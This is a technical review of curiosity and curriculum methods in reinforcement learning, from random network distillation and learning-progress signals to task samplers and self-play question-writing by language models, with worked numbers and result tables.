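With a count-based bonus, an agent's first visit to the pantry earns a reward of 1, its fourth earns 0.5 and its hundredth earns 0.1. The agent needs only a table of counts, and the bonus leads it to spread its visits over every place it can reach. Counting works in a small grid world, but two camera images are almost never identical, so nearly every count stays at one. "Pseudo-counts" address this by estimating how common similar images have been.

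Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure familiarity in a simpler way. They start with a network f that has random weights and never trains, and that turns each image into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network, f̂, trains to copy those numbers on the images the agent has visited. The reward is the copying error:

r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

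Neural networks make smaller errors on images like those they have trained on, so the reward is higher for unfamiliar images. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained f̂ mostly on handwritten zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the training set contained, the smaller f̂'s error on new ones. The target output for a given image is always the same, so, unlike with a world model, randomness in what happens next doesn't directly add to the error.

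Agents using this reward alone found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. With the game's own points added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state found about half. The reward takes little compute, but the method used a lot of experience, with most experiments running for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

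A new image may teach the agent nothing. Television static produces an endless supply of unfamiliar images, so a novelty reward can keep drawing the agent back to the television. Because the reward does not depend on what the world model has learned, it can also send the agent to new places where the model already predicts well.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the inconsistent bonus in random network distillation. It samples the target network's output from a normal distribution and computes the bonus from statistics whose convergence can be analyzed mathematically. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

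### Disagreement and information gain

If several world models start from different random weights and train on the same experience, they will tend to agree about familiar situations and differ about unfamiliar ones. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = Var(f₁(x, a), …, f_N(x, a))

Suppose three models predict that a push will roll the ball 2, 5 and 8 centimeters. The variance of their predictions is 6. If all three predictions move close to 5 centimeters after some practice, the variance falls almost to zero. Schmidhuber (2010) describes his theory of curiosity as a generalization of traditional active learning. Disagreement between models has a direct counterpart in active learning, where the careful learner in the "ba" and "pa" example asked about any sound on which its remaining cut-offs disagreed.

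In principle, disagreement also solves the noisy TV problem. The best single prediction for static is an even gray, and if all the models learn to predict it, the variance between their predictions is zero even though they are all wrong. But with complicated or random events, the models may not converge on the same prediction in the available training time. Memory use also grows with every added model.

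Information gain goes further and keeps a probability for every possible setting of the model's weights. The reward is how far a new observation shifts those probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before:

r = Σ p_after(θ) · log₂(p_after(θ) / p_before(θ))

The sum runs over all the candidate settings θ. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a drawer always holds a spoon or always holds a fork. If it opens the drawer and sees a spoon, the surprisal and the information gain are both 1 bit, because the probability of the spoon hypothesis has risen from one half to one. Now the robot flips a coin that it knows to be fair, and it lands heads. The surprisal is 1 bit too, but the robot's beliefs don't change, so the information gain is zero. If the robot instead starts with no idea how biased the coin is, the first flip gives an information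 gain of about 0.28 bits. After 100 flips split evenly between heads and tails, the next flip gives less than 0.01 bits.

Information gain separates learnable surprises from noise, but calculating it exactly would require considering every possible setting of a network's weights, and modern networks have millions of weights or more. Researchers instead approximate the probabilities of these settings with simpler distributions. Kim and colleagues judge even these approximations impractical for modern deep networks, and Hou and colleagues say they are hard to scale to camera images. Information gain also does not distinguish useful facts from useless ones, so a robot that maximizes it could spend hours learning the position of every floor tile.

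### Tracking progress region by region

An agent can measure learning progress using only the errors it already computes, but the result depends on which errors it compares. If it compares its latest error with its previous one, it can earn a reward without learning. *The Playground Experiment* describes a robot that does this by opening and closing its eyes in front of the static. In the invented example, switching from static to a mastered activity lowers the error from 0.70 to 0.02, an apparent improvement of 0.68, which is more than four times the real progress from practicing with the ball.

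Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, avoid this mistake by comparing errors only within the same kind of situation. The robot works out the kinds for itself:

1. Store each experience as the sensor readings, the action and the readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, split it in two at some value of one sensor or motor. Choose the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
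3. Give each region its own predictor and train it only on that region's experiences.
4. After every action, add the squared prediction error to the list for the region in which the action took place.
5. Compute each region's learning progress from its list.
6. Consider the possible actions, find the region each belongs to, and take the action whose region shows the most progress. Occasionally take a random action instead, in case another region has become learnable.

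Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Discovering Communication*, give typical settings for step 5. If ē(t) is the average of a region's latest 26 errors after its t-th visit, then

learning progress = ē(t − 15) − ē(t)

Time here is measured in visits to the region, so a robot that leaves the ball for an hour can resume the comparison where it stopped. Computing both averages requires 41 recorded errors in the region.

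Oudeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker, which had to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy move at random. Sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in a third made it stand still, and the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds in a complicated but learnable way. Nobody told the robot about these ranges. After about 250 actions, it concentrated on sounds that made the toy jump, which made the distance easy to predict. Later it switched to sounds that made the toy stand still. It rarely used those that made the toy move at random.

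A robot that chose at random was ahead at first, because it spent a third of its time on the difficult range while the curious robot was still practicing on the easy one. In a typical run, the curious robot switched to the difficult range after about 3,000 actions and soon overtook the random robot. Over 100 runs, the curious robot reached its final accuracy on the difficult range about 2.6 times faster than the random robot, counted in actions, and its final error was slightly lower. The curious robot's practice order was a self-generated curriculum, since it came entirely from the robot's own errors.

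### Comparing the signals in one room

Kim and colleagues compared learning progress with the other signals under the same conditions. A simulated agent stood in the middle of a room and could only turn. Each quarter of the room held a different kind of object, and the agent could see at most one kind at a time. One kind stayed still, one moved back and forth, one moved at random, and one behaved like an animal or a person, for example by chasing another object or playing peekaboo, hiding when the agent looked at it. A second, noisier room had random movement in three quarters and lifelike behavior in the fourth. The agent had to learn to predict all the movements.

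The main signal, γ-Progress, compares the world model's current error with that of an older version of itself:

r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

Storing many old versions would take too much memory, so the program keeps a single running average. After each training step, it replaces θ_old with γ · θ_old + (1 − γ) · θ_new. With γ at 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 steps. Random movement earns little reward because the old and new versions predict it equally badly.

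The scores below show final performance (the inverse of prediction error) relative to an agent that turned at random. A score of 1 is no better than random, and higher is better. The last column counts how many of the eight lifelike behaviors left the agent fixated on random movement in the noisier room.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisier room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
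| Progress since the previous update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

In the noisier room, every signal except learning progress did worse than turning at random. Random network distillation rewarded random movement because the objects ended up in so many different positions. In the disagreement method, the three models' predictions of this movement never converged.

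The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The standard errors for γ-Progress are large (3.57 in the mixed room and 5.29 in the noisier one), and the paper's performance plots use only the best five of ten runs. Memory limits restricted the disagreement method to three models. The agent also received the exact positions of the objects it could see, so it didn't have to learn to interpret images. Kim and colleagues designed the rooms to contain a lot of noise, which favors a signal unaffected by noise.

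### Scarce practice and forgotten skills

An agent rewarded for progress since the previous update avoided the noise, but for seven of the eight behaviors it showed no clear preference for anything, because the two versions of the model were too similar for the difference in their errors to guide it. Comparing versions that are further apart gives a clearer signal but can reward the agent for improvements that ended long ago. Comparing versions that are close together may lead an agent to give up on a difficult skill before any progress shows.

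Learning progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two uncertain averages. Suppose the error in predicting the ball varies from push to push with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the robot averages five pushes before practice and five after, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/5), or about 0.19, which is larger than the true improvement of 0.15. To reduce the standard error to half the true improvement, or 0.075, the robot needs 32 pushes before practice and 32 after. By then it may have learned most of what it can from the ball.

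The problem gets worse when the agent has more activities to choose from. Measured progress on static also varies around its true value of zero, so an agent that always picks the highest of 1,000 estimates will often pick one that is high by luck. The problem is especially severe for an agent learning words, because many words appear only a few times, which leaves few measurements to average.

Forgetting distorts the measure in another way. When a single network learns everything, practice with the ball can change weights that it uses to predict the drawer. The drawer's error rises, but the agent's recorded error stays low until it returns to the drawer. If it returns, the first errors are higher than the recorded ones, so measured progress is negative and the agent leaves just when practice would help. If it stays long enough to relearn the skill, it is rewarded twice for the same progress.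 In principle, an agent could collect rewards indefinitely by forgetting and relearning two skills in turn.

Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor, partly so that training on the ball couldn't make the robot forget what it had learned about the drawer. But this also means that nothing the robot learns in one region helps it in another. That would be a serious loss in language, where a grammatical pattern learned with one verb applies to many others.

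### Predicting the old error

Hou and colleagues replace the regions with a second network that estimates what the world model's error was before its latest update. This error model, g, trains on a list of recent situations, actions and errors. The reward is the difference between its estimate and the current error:

r = g(x, a) − log(error of the current world model)

Because g generalizes across similar situations, the agent can estimate progress in situations it has encountered only once or twice. It also does not need to store an old world model. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise is normally distributed, the reward is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. This does not guarantee that a higher reward always means more information.

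The logarithm also changes which improvements the agent prefers. Reducing the error from 0.50 to 0.35 earns a reward of about 0.36, while reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 earns 0.69, although the second reduction is one-fifteenth as large. An agent with this reward may keep practicing a skill it has nearly mastered.

In one test, the agent had to explore the possible positions and speeds of a simulated car in a valley. A second version added an action that froze the car and displayed random readings, like a remote control for a noisy TV. The table gives the share of 100 position-and-speed combinations that each method reached, averaged over five runs. "Error minus estimated noise" is the method from *How to Stay Curious*, in which the model also predicts how noisy each outcome will be and subtracts that estimate from its error.

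| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Disagreement and prediction error explored more than learning progress when there was no noise. When noise was present, prediction error explored far less, and learning progress explored slightly more than disagreement. But the result for learning progress varied by about 15 points either way, so five runs are too few to tell which of the two is better. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress reached the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340. In the version without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations reached slightly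 more places than any other.

The new signal also did well without added noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues' agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million.

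## Choosing and inventing tasks of the right difficulty

An intrinsic reward like a curious robot's scores one observation at a time. A learner can also choose whole tasks, such as crossing a maze or carrying out a command, each with a pass-or-fail test. How much the learner can gain from a task then depends on p, the learner's current success rate on it.

Many training programs reinforce an attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the average for that task. If a robot fails every time it tries to fold a cloth, all its attempts equal the average and the policy has no reason to change. The same is true if it succeeds every time. In between, a success (reward 1) beats the average by 1 − p and has probability p, while a failure (reward 0) falls short by p and has probability 1 − p. The average squared difference is

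p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail outcome is p(1 − p). This variance peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, drops to 0.0475 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and is zero when p is 0 or 1. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call it learnability and interpret it as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room left for improvement, 1 − p.

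A sampler that assigns practice in proportion to learnability would divide 100 attempts among three commands like this:

| Command | Success rate | p(1 − p) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 14 |
| Put the cup in the bowl | 0.50 | 0.25 | 72 |
| Fold the cloth | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 14 |

The sampler gives equal value to a skill the robot has nearly mastered and one it has barely begun. It also requires an estimate of the success rate p, which takes repeated attempts. A task with a true success rate of 0.05 produces no successes in 60 per cent of ten-attempt trials, which makes it look impossible.

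A middling success rate doesn't always mean that the learner can improve. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the video game Minecraft. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens one time in five, its success rate stays at 0.2 however good it gets. Because p(1 − p) then stays at 0.16, the sampler keeps assigning the task, much as a robot rewarded for prediction error keeps watching static.

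### Task bandits and the Minecraft study

In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler divides a fixed number of plays among machines with unknown payouts and has to try each one often enough to find the good ones. In a task bandit, each task is a machine and the reward is learning progress, measured here as the recent change in the success rate. Once the agent has mastered a task, such as obtaining jungle planks, its success rate stops changing and the task no longer gives a reward.

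*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), an early example, used five Minecraft navigation tasks, from a single room with a target to four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that trained only on the four-room task made no progress. Automatic task choice did about as well as a hand-made schedule of 2 million steps, so it saved a designer's work more than it saved training experience.

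Kanitscheider and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested a much longer list of tasks in 2021. Their agent had five minutes of game time to obtain a specified item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to diamond tools. To get many of these items, it first needed others. If each of N tasks becomes learnable only after the one before it, a learner that picks tasks uniformly at random spends only 1/N of its attempts on the next task it is ready to learn.

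Their sampler works as follows:

1. Keep two running averages of the success rate on each task, one of which responds more slowly.
2. Take the gap between them as learning progress, and give extra weight to tasks with low success rates.
3. Draw about 90 per cent of attempts from the fifth of tasks with the most progress, and the rest from the others.

They also added an exploration bonus, a small reward for collecting any item on the list, whatever the agent had been told to fetch. The bonus halved each time the agent collected the same item again in an episode. In the table, an item counts as learned if the agent fetched it on request more than 5 per cent of the time.

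| Training | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Uniform task choice | 17 |
| Uniform, with a fixed bonus | 43 |
| Uniform, with a bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Tasks chosen by gains in success rate, with the same bonus | 79 |
| Tasks chosen by gains or losses, with the same bonus | 82 |

With the fixed bonus, an agent told to find a diamond could often earn more reward by picking up dirt and planks. Dropping an item from the bonus once the agent's success rate on it passed 10 per cent removed that incentive and allowed a bonus ten times as large.

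Most of the improvement came from the bonus. Choosing tasks accounts for about 12 of the 65 items that the best agent added to the uniform baseline. Kanitscheider and colleagues didn't run the curriculum without the bonus, so the curriculum's effect alone is unknown. They plotted only one run per condition because each took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs. The improved bonus also depends on the agent's own success rates, so it adapts training to the learner even when the tasks are random.

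The agent repeatedly forgot what it had learned when the sampler tracked only gains in success rate. When the agent improved at finding saplings, the sampler assigned surface tasks more often. The agent then improved at finding other surface items, so the sampler assigned still more surface tasks. Meanwhile, the agent lost the ability to fetch underground items on request. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps it began to relearn them, and the sampler counted the relearning as progress. Tracking losses as well as gains broke the cycle, because the agent practiced a task again as soon as its success rate fell.

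### Replaying levels with high regret

A fixed list of tasks isn't practical when a program can generate millions of mazes or terrains, which researchers call levels. One family of methods looks for levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. If the best possible score on a maze is 1 and the agent averages 0.3, the regret is 0.7. If a wall makes the goal unreachable, no agent can score, so the regret is zero and the level gets no priority.

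Calculating regret requires the best possible policy for every level, which nobody has. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two ways around this. PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and a level generator that earns the difference between the two agents' scores. Prioritized level replay is simpler:

1. Generate random levels and let the agent try them.
2. Estimate the regret on each, for example from how far the agent's results exceeded its own predictions.
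3. Store the levels with the highest estimates.
4. Train on stored levels, favoring those with high estimates and those the agent hasn't tried for a while.

A variant called ACCEL also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, so that new levels start from ones that were recently useful.

Rutherford and colleagues checked what the estimates measure. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. One common estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered were also prioritized. The agents were therefore spending much of their practice on levels where they had little left to learn.

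The paper's own method chooses levels directly by their learnability, p(1 − p). By default, it tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains for 50 rounds on batches that are half kept levels and half new random ones. Then it discards the kept levels and tests again. With a single robot, the method had about the same average success rate over all levels as the methods it was compared with, but did better on each agent's worst levels.

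The same sampler did about as well when it used nearly exact regret, which is 1 − p on levels known to be solvable, so the problem seems to be the estimates of regret rather than regret itself. When it was not known which levels were solvable, 1 − p was highest on impossible levels, and the sampler performed poorly.

### Setters, solvers and self-made goals

A second policy can also set the tasks. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) summarizes asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017. A setter called Alice acts in the environment, and a solver called Bob then has to repeat or undo what she did. If Alice opens a drawer and takes out a spoon, Bob might have to put the spoon back and close the drawer.

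Suppose Alice earns a point for every step by which Bob is slower than she was. She earns the most from tasks that she can do quickly but that take Bob a long time. Once Bob has learned a task, it no longer earns her points, so she has to find another. If Bob must repeat a task from the same starting position, Alice has already shown that it is possible by doing it herself. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the tasks are useful to anyone else, so Alice could spend a long time inventing useless ones, such as arranging objects in awkward ways.

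A setter that doesn't have to perform its own tasks lacks this check. In *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), a teacher network picks tasks from a list in a zero-sum game against the student. It learns to pick tasks the student does badly on, which could include tasks the student will never learn. To counter this, the student first practices every task, and the teacher gets an extra reward for spreading its choices across tasks. The teacher can also pick mastered tasks so rarely that the student forgets them, as with the Minecraft sampler that tracked only gains. Language models can fill both roles too, with one writing problems for the other.

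An agent can set its own goals without an opponent to beat. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) trained a network to propose goals that the agent achieved sometimes but not always. Pappalardo's method, ULEE, does this in a grid of rooms containing objects, where a goal might be to have a certain number of each object left on the grid.

1. A search policy explores the rooms, and each situation it reaches becomes a candidate goal. Its reward is the predicted difficulty of these goals for the main policy.
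2. A separate network predicts that difficulty, so that the main policy doesn't have to attempt every candidate.
3. The program picks a goal at random from those within a chosen range of difficulty.
4. The main policy attempts the goal over several episodes, and the result becomes training data for the difficulty predictor.

Pappalardo measures difficulty only in the last few of those episodes, after the policy has had time to adapt. A goal that is hard at first but easy after a little exploration therefore counts as easy, which pushes the curriculum towards harder goals. The resulting policy explored and adapted to unfamiliar tasks better than policies trained from scratch or with other curricula. During training, the goal system had access to the full state of the grid, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

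Agents fail many attempts even at well-chosen goals, and hindsight relabelling turns some of these failures into successful examples of other goals. Suppose a robot tries to put a cup in a bowl but drops it on a plate. The program stores the attempt as a failure at "cup in the bowl", then stores a copy in which the goal was "cup on the plate" and the reward is 1. If the policy takes the goal as an input, training on the copy teaches it how to reach the plate, and some of what it learns will also help it reach the bowl.

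Relabelling gives the agent something to learn from even if p is zero for the original goal. It requires an easy way to state what the agent achieved. When goals are cup positions, the program can read off the coordinates, but when they are spoken commands, a person or another system must describe the result in words. Relabelling also teaches the agent only about outcomes it already reaches. If the cup never leaves the table, every relabelled example has a goal in which the cup stays on the table.

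### Random coverage before active selection

PATH, a 2026 method, combines random exploration with regret. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) assume that a designer has already arranged the levels in a graph, where each link leads from a level to a slightly harder version of it. In their maze task, each link adds one to five blocks to a room that starts empty and can hold 60.

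PATH begins by following many routes through the graph in parallel, picking routes at random and training the agent on the current level of each. When the agent's average score on a level reaches a threshold, that route advances to a randomly chosen harder level. If the agent does not reach the threshold within a set number of tries, PATH abandons the route and starts another from an easy level. After enough routes have ended, PATH switches to active selection, which favors levels with high estimated regret. When the agent masters one of these levels, PATH adds several of its harder neighbors.

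In the mazes, PATH never made the switch within the 20,000 training updates. With random routes alone, it solved 99.4 per cent of 1,000 random test mazes, but this test was easy, since training on uniformly random mazes gave 95.0 per cent. The gap was wider on ten difficult hand-made mazes, where PATH averaged 98 per cent, ACCEL 84, level replay 79 and uniform sampling 66.

Active selection mattered more in BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses gaps, stumps and stairs. PATH switched after 8,000 of the 20,000 updates.

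| Method | Random terrains solved | Graphics processor hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random levels | 1% | 60 |
| Level replay | 2% | 160 |
| ACCEL | 4% | 160 |
| PATH | 11% | 100 |

Liu and Chen also ran each phase separately. On terrain with gaps, random routes improved quickly and then plateaued because they kept returning to similar levels. Active selection from the start was slower at first but eventually overtook them. Early on, almost every level has high regret, so the estimates are little help in choosing where to go, and sending many routes out from a few levels leaves much of the graph unexplored. The combination solved more random terrains than either phase alone.

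The routes are random, but the agent has to pass each level before a harder one appears, so its own success still controls the difficulty. The graph also includes a human judgement about which levels are harder. The maze results therefore support using the graph and the passing threshold, but provide no evidence for choosing levels by regret.

### How hard random sampling is to beat

If random routes do this well, searching for the best task may not be worthwhile. Rutherford and colleagues found that when several robots had to navigate at once, established regret methods did no better than random levels, but their own learnability sampler did better.

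Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested the objection directly. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen curricula, five times each, and gave every method the same number of training steps on a given robot. Two curricula were random controls, one that drew only easy levels, at a tenth of full difficulty, and one that drew a random difficulty for each level. The table shows success rates for two of the robots. "Familiar" levels were random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, and "new" levels had kinds of terrain that no method trained on.

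| Curriculum | Go1, familiar | Go1, new | Barkour, familiar | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Level replay scored by p(1 − p) | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| Edited easy levels scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 59.0% | 30.1% |
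| Promotion after success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

On familiar levels, the best curricula beat easy random sampling by less than three points. An experimenter who compared a curriculum only with full-range sampling would have credited active choice with a gain that came mostly from easier training levels. Part of that gain may come from the choice of test levels, which at a quarter of full difficulty are more like the easy training levels than the full-range ones. But for every robot, full-range sampling also did significantly worse than the best method on full-difficulty levels, which it had trained on.

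The case for active methods is stronger on new terrain, where the promotion rule beat easy random sampling by 7 points on Go1 and 14 on Barkour. The rule is simple and close to PATH's random phase. A group of simulated robots moves to a harder version of its terrain when at least half of them succeed, and to an easier one when they don't get far enough. It needs no regret estimate or stored levels. Gilewicz and colleagues found it among the statistically best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons, more often than any other method. Unlike the random controls, it doesn't need someone to pick a suitable range of difficulty in advance, because it finds one as the robot learns.

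Difficulty estimates also go out of date. Suppose a task's success rate was 0.5 when the program last measured it, and practice has since raised it to 0.95. The stored learnability, p(1 − p), is 0.25 but the true value is 0.0475, so the sampler gives the task about five times the weight it should. Rutherford and colleagues therefore rebuild their set of levels from scratch at regular intervals. Gilewicz and colleagues used the same score without this rebuilding, so their results don't show how well the full method would have done. Pappalardo trains the difficulty predictor only on recent goals.

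Fresh estimates take interactions that could otherwise be used for practice. In the quadruped benchmark, the methods that stored levels used between a fifth and a quarter of their steps to score levels, and the policy learned nothing from those steps. A fair count of interactions has to include them. Rutherford and colleagues' tests were practical because their simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel, which a physical robot or a human conversation partner can't do.

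### Reaching a target or becoming more general

Whether a curriculum helps also depends on its purpose. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) judges a sequence of tasks by how quickly or how well the agent learns one target task, and counts the experience used on earlier tasks against the sequence. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims instead for overall competence across a space of tasks, some of which the agent may never master.

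A method can do well on new levels even if it does badly on familiar ones. On Barkour, replay scored by p(1 − p) was far behind on familiar levels but had the best result of all fourteen curricula on new terrain. On three of the five robots, the method that led on familiar levels did not lead on new ones.

People show a similar tension. In *Children Spontaneously Design Curricula to Tackle Challenging Tasks*, Dahmani, Yiu and Gopnik (2025) had children aged five to seven play a video game in which they crossed a river by hopping between logs. Each child first failed a target level, then had up to ten rounds to pass it and win a sticker. Some could choose their level each round, while others had to keep playing the target level. The children who chose tended to move up after doing well and to stay put or move down otherwise, much like the promotion rule. But 78.6 per cent of them passed the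 target level, compared with 94.4 per cent of the children who practiced only that level. The study had 33 children, so the gap amounts to two or three of them.

The agent in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* learned nothing when it trained only on its target task, but the children did well on theirs. This may be because a child who falls in the water at the fourth log has still learned how to cross three, while the agent may have had no partial success to build on. Easier tasks save the most experience when the target task gives no feedback at all, and the researchers who studied the children acknowledge that their games may have been too easy to require easier practice first.

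Adults played a more complicated maze game. Everyone who practiced only the target level passed it, in an average of 3.5 rounds. Of those who chose their own levels, 70 per cent passed it, in an average of 6.8 rounds. The adults who chose their own levels explained the rules better afterwards. Varied practice may give a broader understanding, but this group also played nearly twice as many rounds, and those who played longer tended to improve their explanations more. Dahmani and colleagues did not test either group on a new game, and they leave the yoked control, which would show whether the players' own choices mattered, for later work.

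## Language models that write their own training problems

A language model can write problems as well as solve them, because both tasks consist of producing text. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems and answers that people have collected, so that a program can check the model's attempts. If the model writes the problems itself, developers need another source of answers.

### Python as the answer key

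*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets the answers by running code. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and Python computes the output. For example, if the program reverses a list and drops the first item, the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 2, 1. The task can then be to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of what it does.

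The process starts from a single program that returns whatever it receives, and then repeats these steps:

1. The model reads six of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the new program twice. The task is invalid if the program crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs.
3. The same model attempts the valid task eight times, and its success rate, p, determines the reward for proposing the task.
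4. The model attempts a batch of valid tasks for training, and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that Python confirms.
5. The training program adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

For a valid task, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and r = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1

If the model solves a task in two of the eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is 0.25 for six successes and zero if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

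Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, for a task solved only once in eight attempts. Very hard tasks earn less on average because all eight attempts often fail, which makes the reward zero. The expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where p is now the true success rate, and it peaks when p is about 26 per cent. The reward therefore favors harder tasks than the learnability score p(1 − p) does.

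The main tests used versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 7 billion weights. Absolute Zero raised the coding version's average score on programming and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although Absolute Zero trained it only on code tasks. Zhao and colleagues compare the 50.4 with 48.6 for the best rival, which trained on 57,000 collected problems. But that rival started from the general version of Qwen2.5. With that version, Absolute Zero reached only 46.8, so the collected problems were slightly better.

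Most of the gain didn't depend on training the model to propose tasks. With only the solver role trained, the general model still reached 45.4, so rewarding good proposals added 1.4 points of the 7-point total gain. Removing earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8. Variety may matter more here than well-judged difficulty, but each condition has only one score, so the 1.4-point gap could be noise.

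Absolute Zero saves people the work of writing problems, but choosing them takes computation. At the published settings, each training step uses up to 1,536 attempts to score new proposals and 192 to train the solver.

### Two models and a vote

Python can't mark a question like "How many ways can six people sit at a round table?" unless somebody first turns it into code. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without an outside checker. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

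r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, a question on which six of the ten answers agree earns 0.8, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing. After a few updates the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven answers agreed. Then the cycle starts again.

The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for two sizes of a newer Qwen model. In the "untrained Challenger" control, the Solver practices on questions from a Challenger that has not been trained to write them.

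| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| Untrained Challenger | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 53.7 |

Training the Challenger accounts for about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain and a third of the larger one's. In a separate comparison, the smaller model averaged 50.6 after training on human-labeled maths problems, slightly more than after training on its own questions.

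The vote becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues had an outside model, Google's Gemini, check the voted answers after each round. They also tested a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Score, two models | Voted answers correct | Score, one model | Voted answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
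| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The two-model version was still improving in round 3, when about half of its answer key was wrong, and then got worse. Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, because a much smaller model began to get worse when 71 per cent of its voted answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety. The proof that self-chosen prompts can reduce the number of demonstrations needed assumes a checker that never errs, but R-Zero's checking becomes less accurate with every round.

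### Predicting progress from the wording of a goal

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both judge a task by the solver's current success rate. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model predict its own learning progress on goals stated in words. The agent picks these goals from a list rather than writing them. It plays a text game, Little-Zoo, where it moves between objects and picks them up to carry out instructions such as "grow lion". Growing a lion requires a plant-eating animal, which requires a plant, which requires water, so the goal is impossible if the scene contains no water.

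The main experiment had 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible and about 25 (0.1 per cent) involved growing carnivores. An agent that chose at random for all 500,000 episodes would try each goal about 20 times, which is too few to measure progress on each goal separately.

MAGELLAN shares evidence between goals with related meanings. A second copy of the agent's language model reads a goal, and a small network on top turns its internal representation into a predicted chance of success, C(g). Both train on the outcomes of recent episodes. The program also keeps older versions of this predictor and computes

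progress = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

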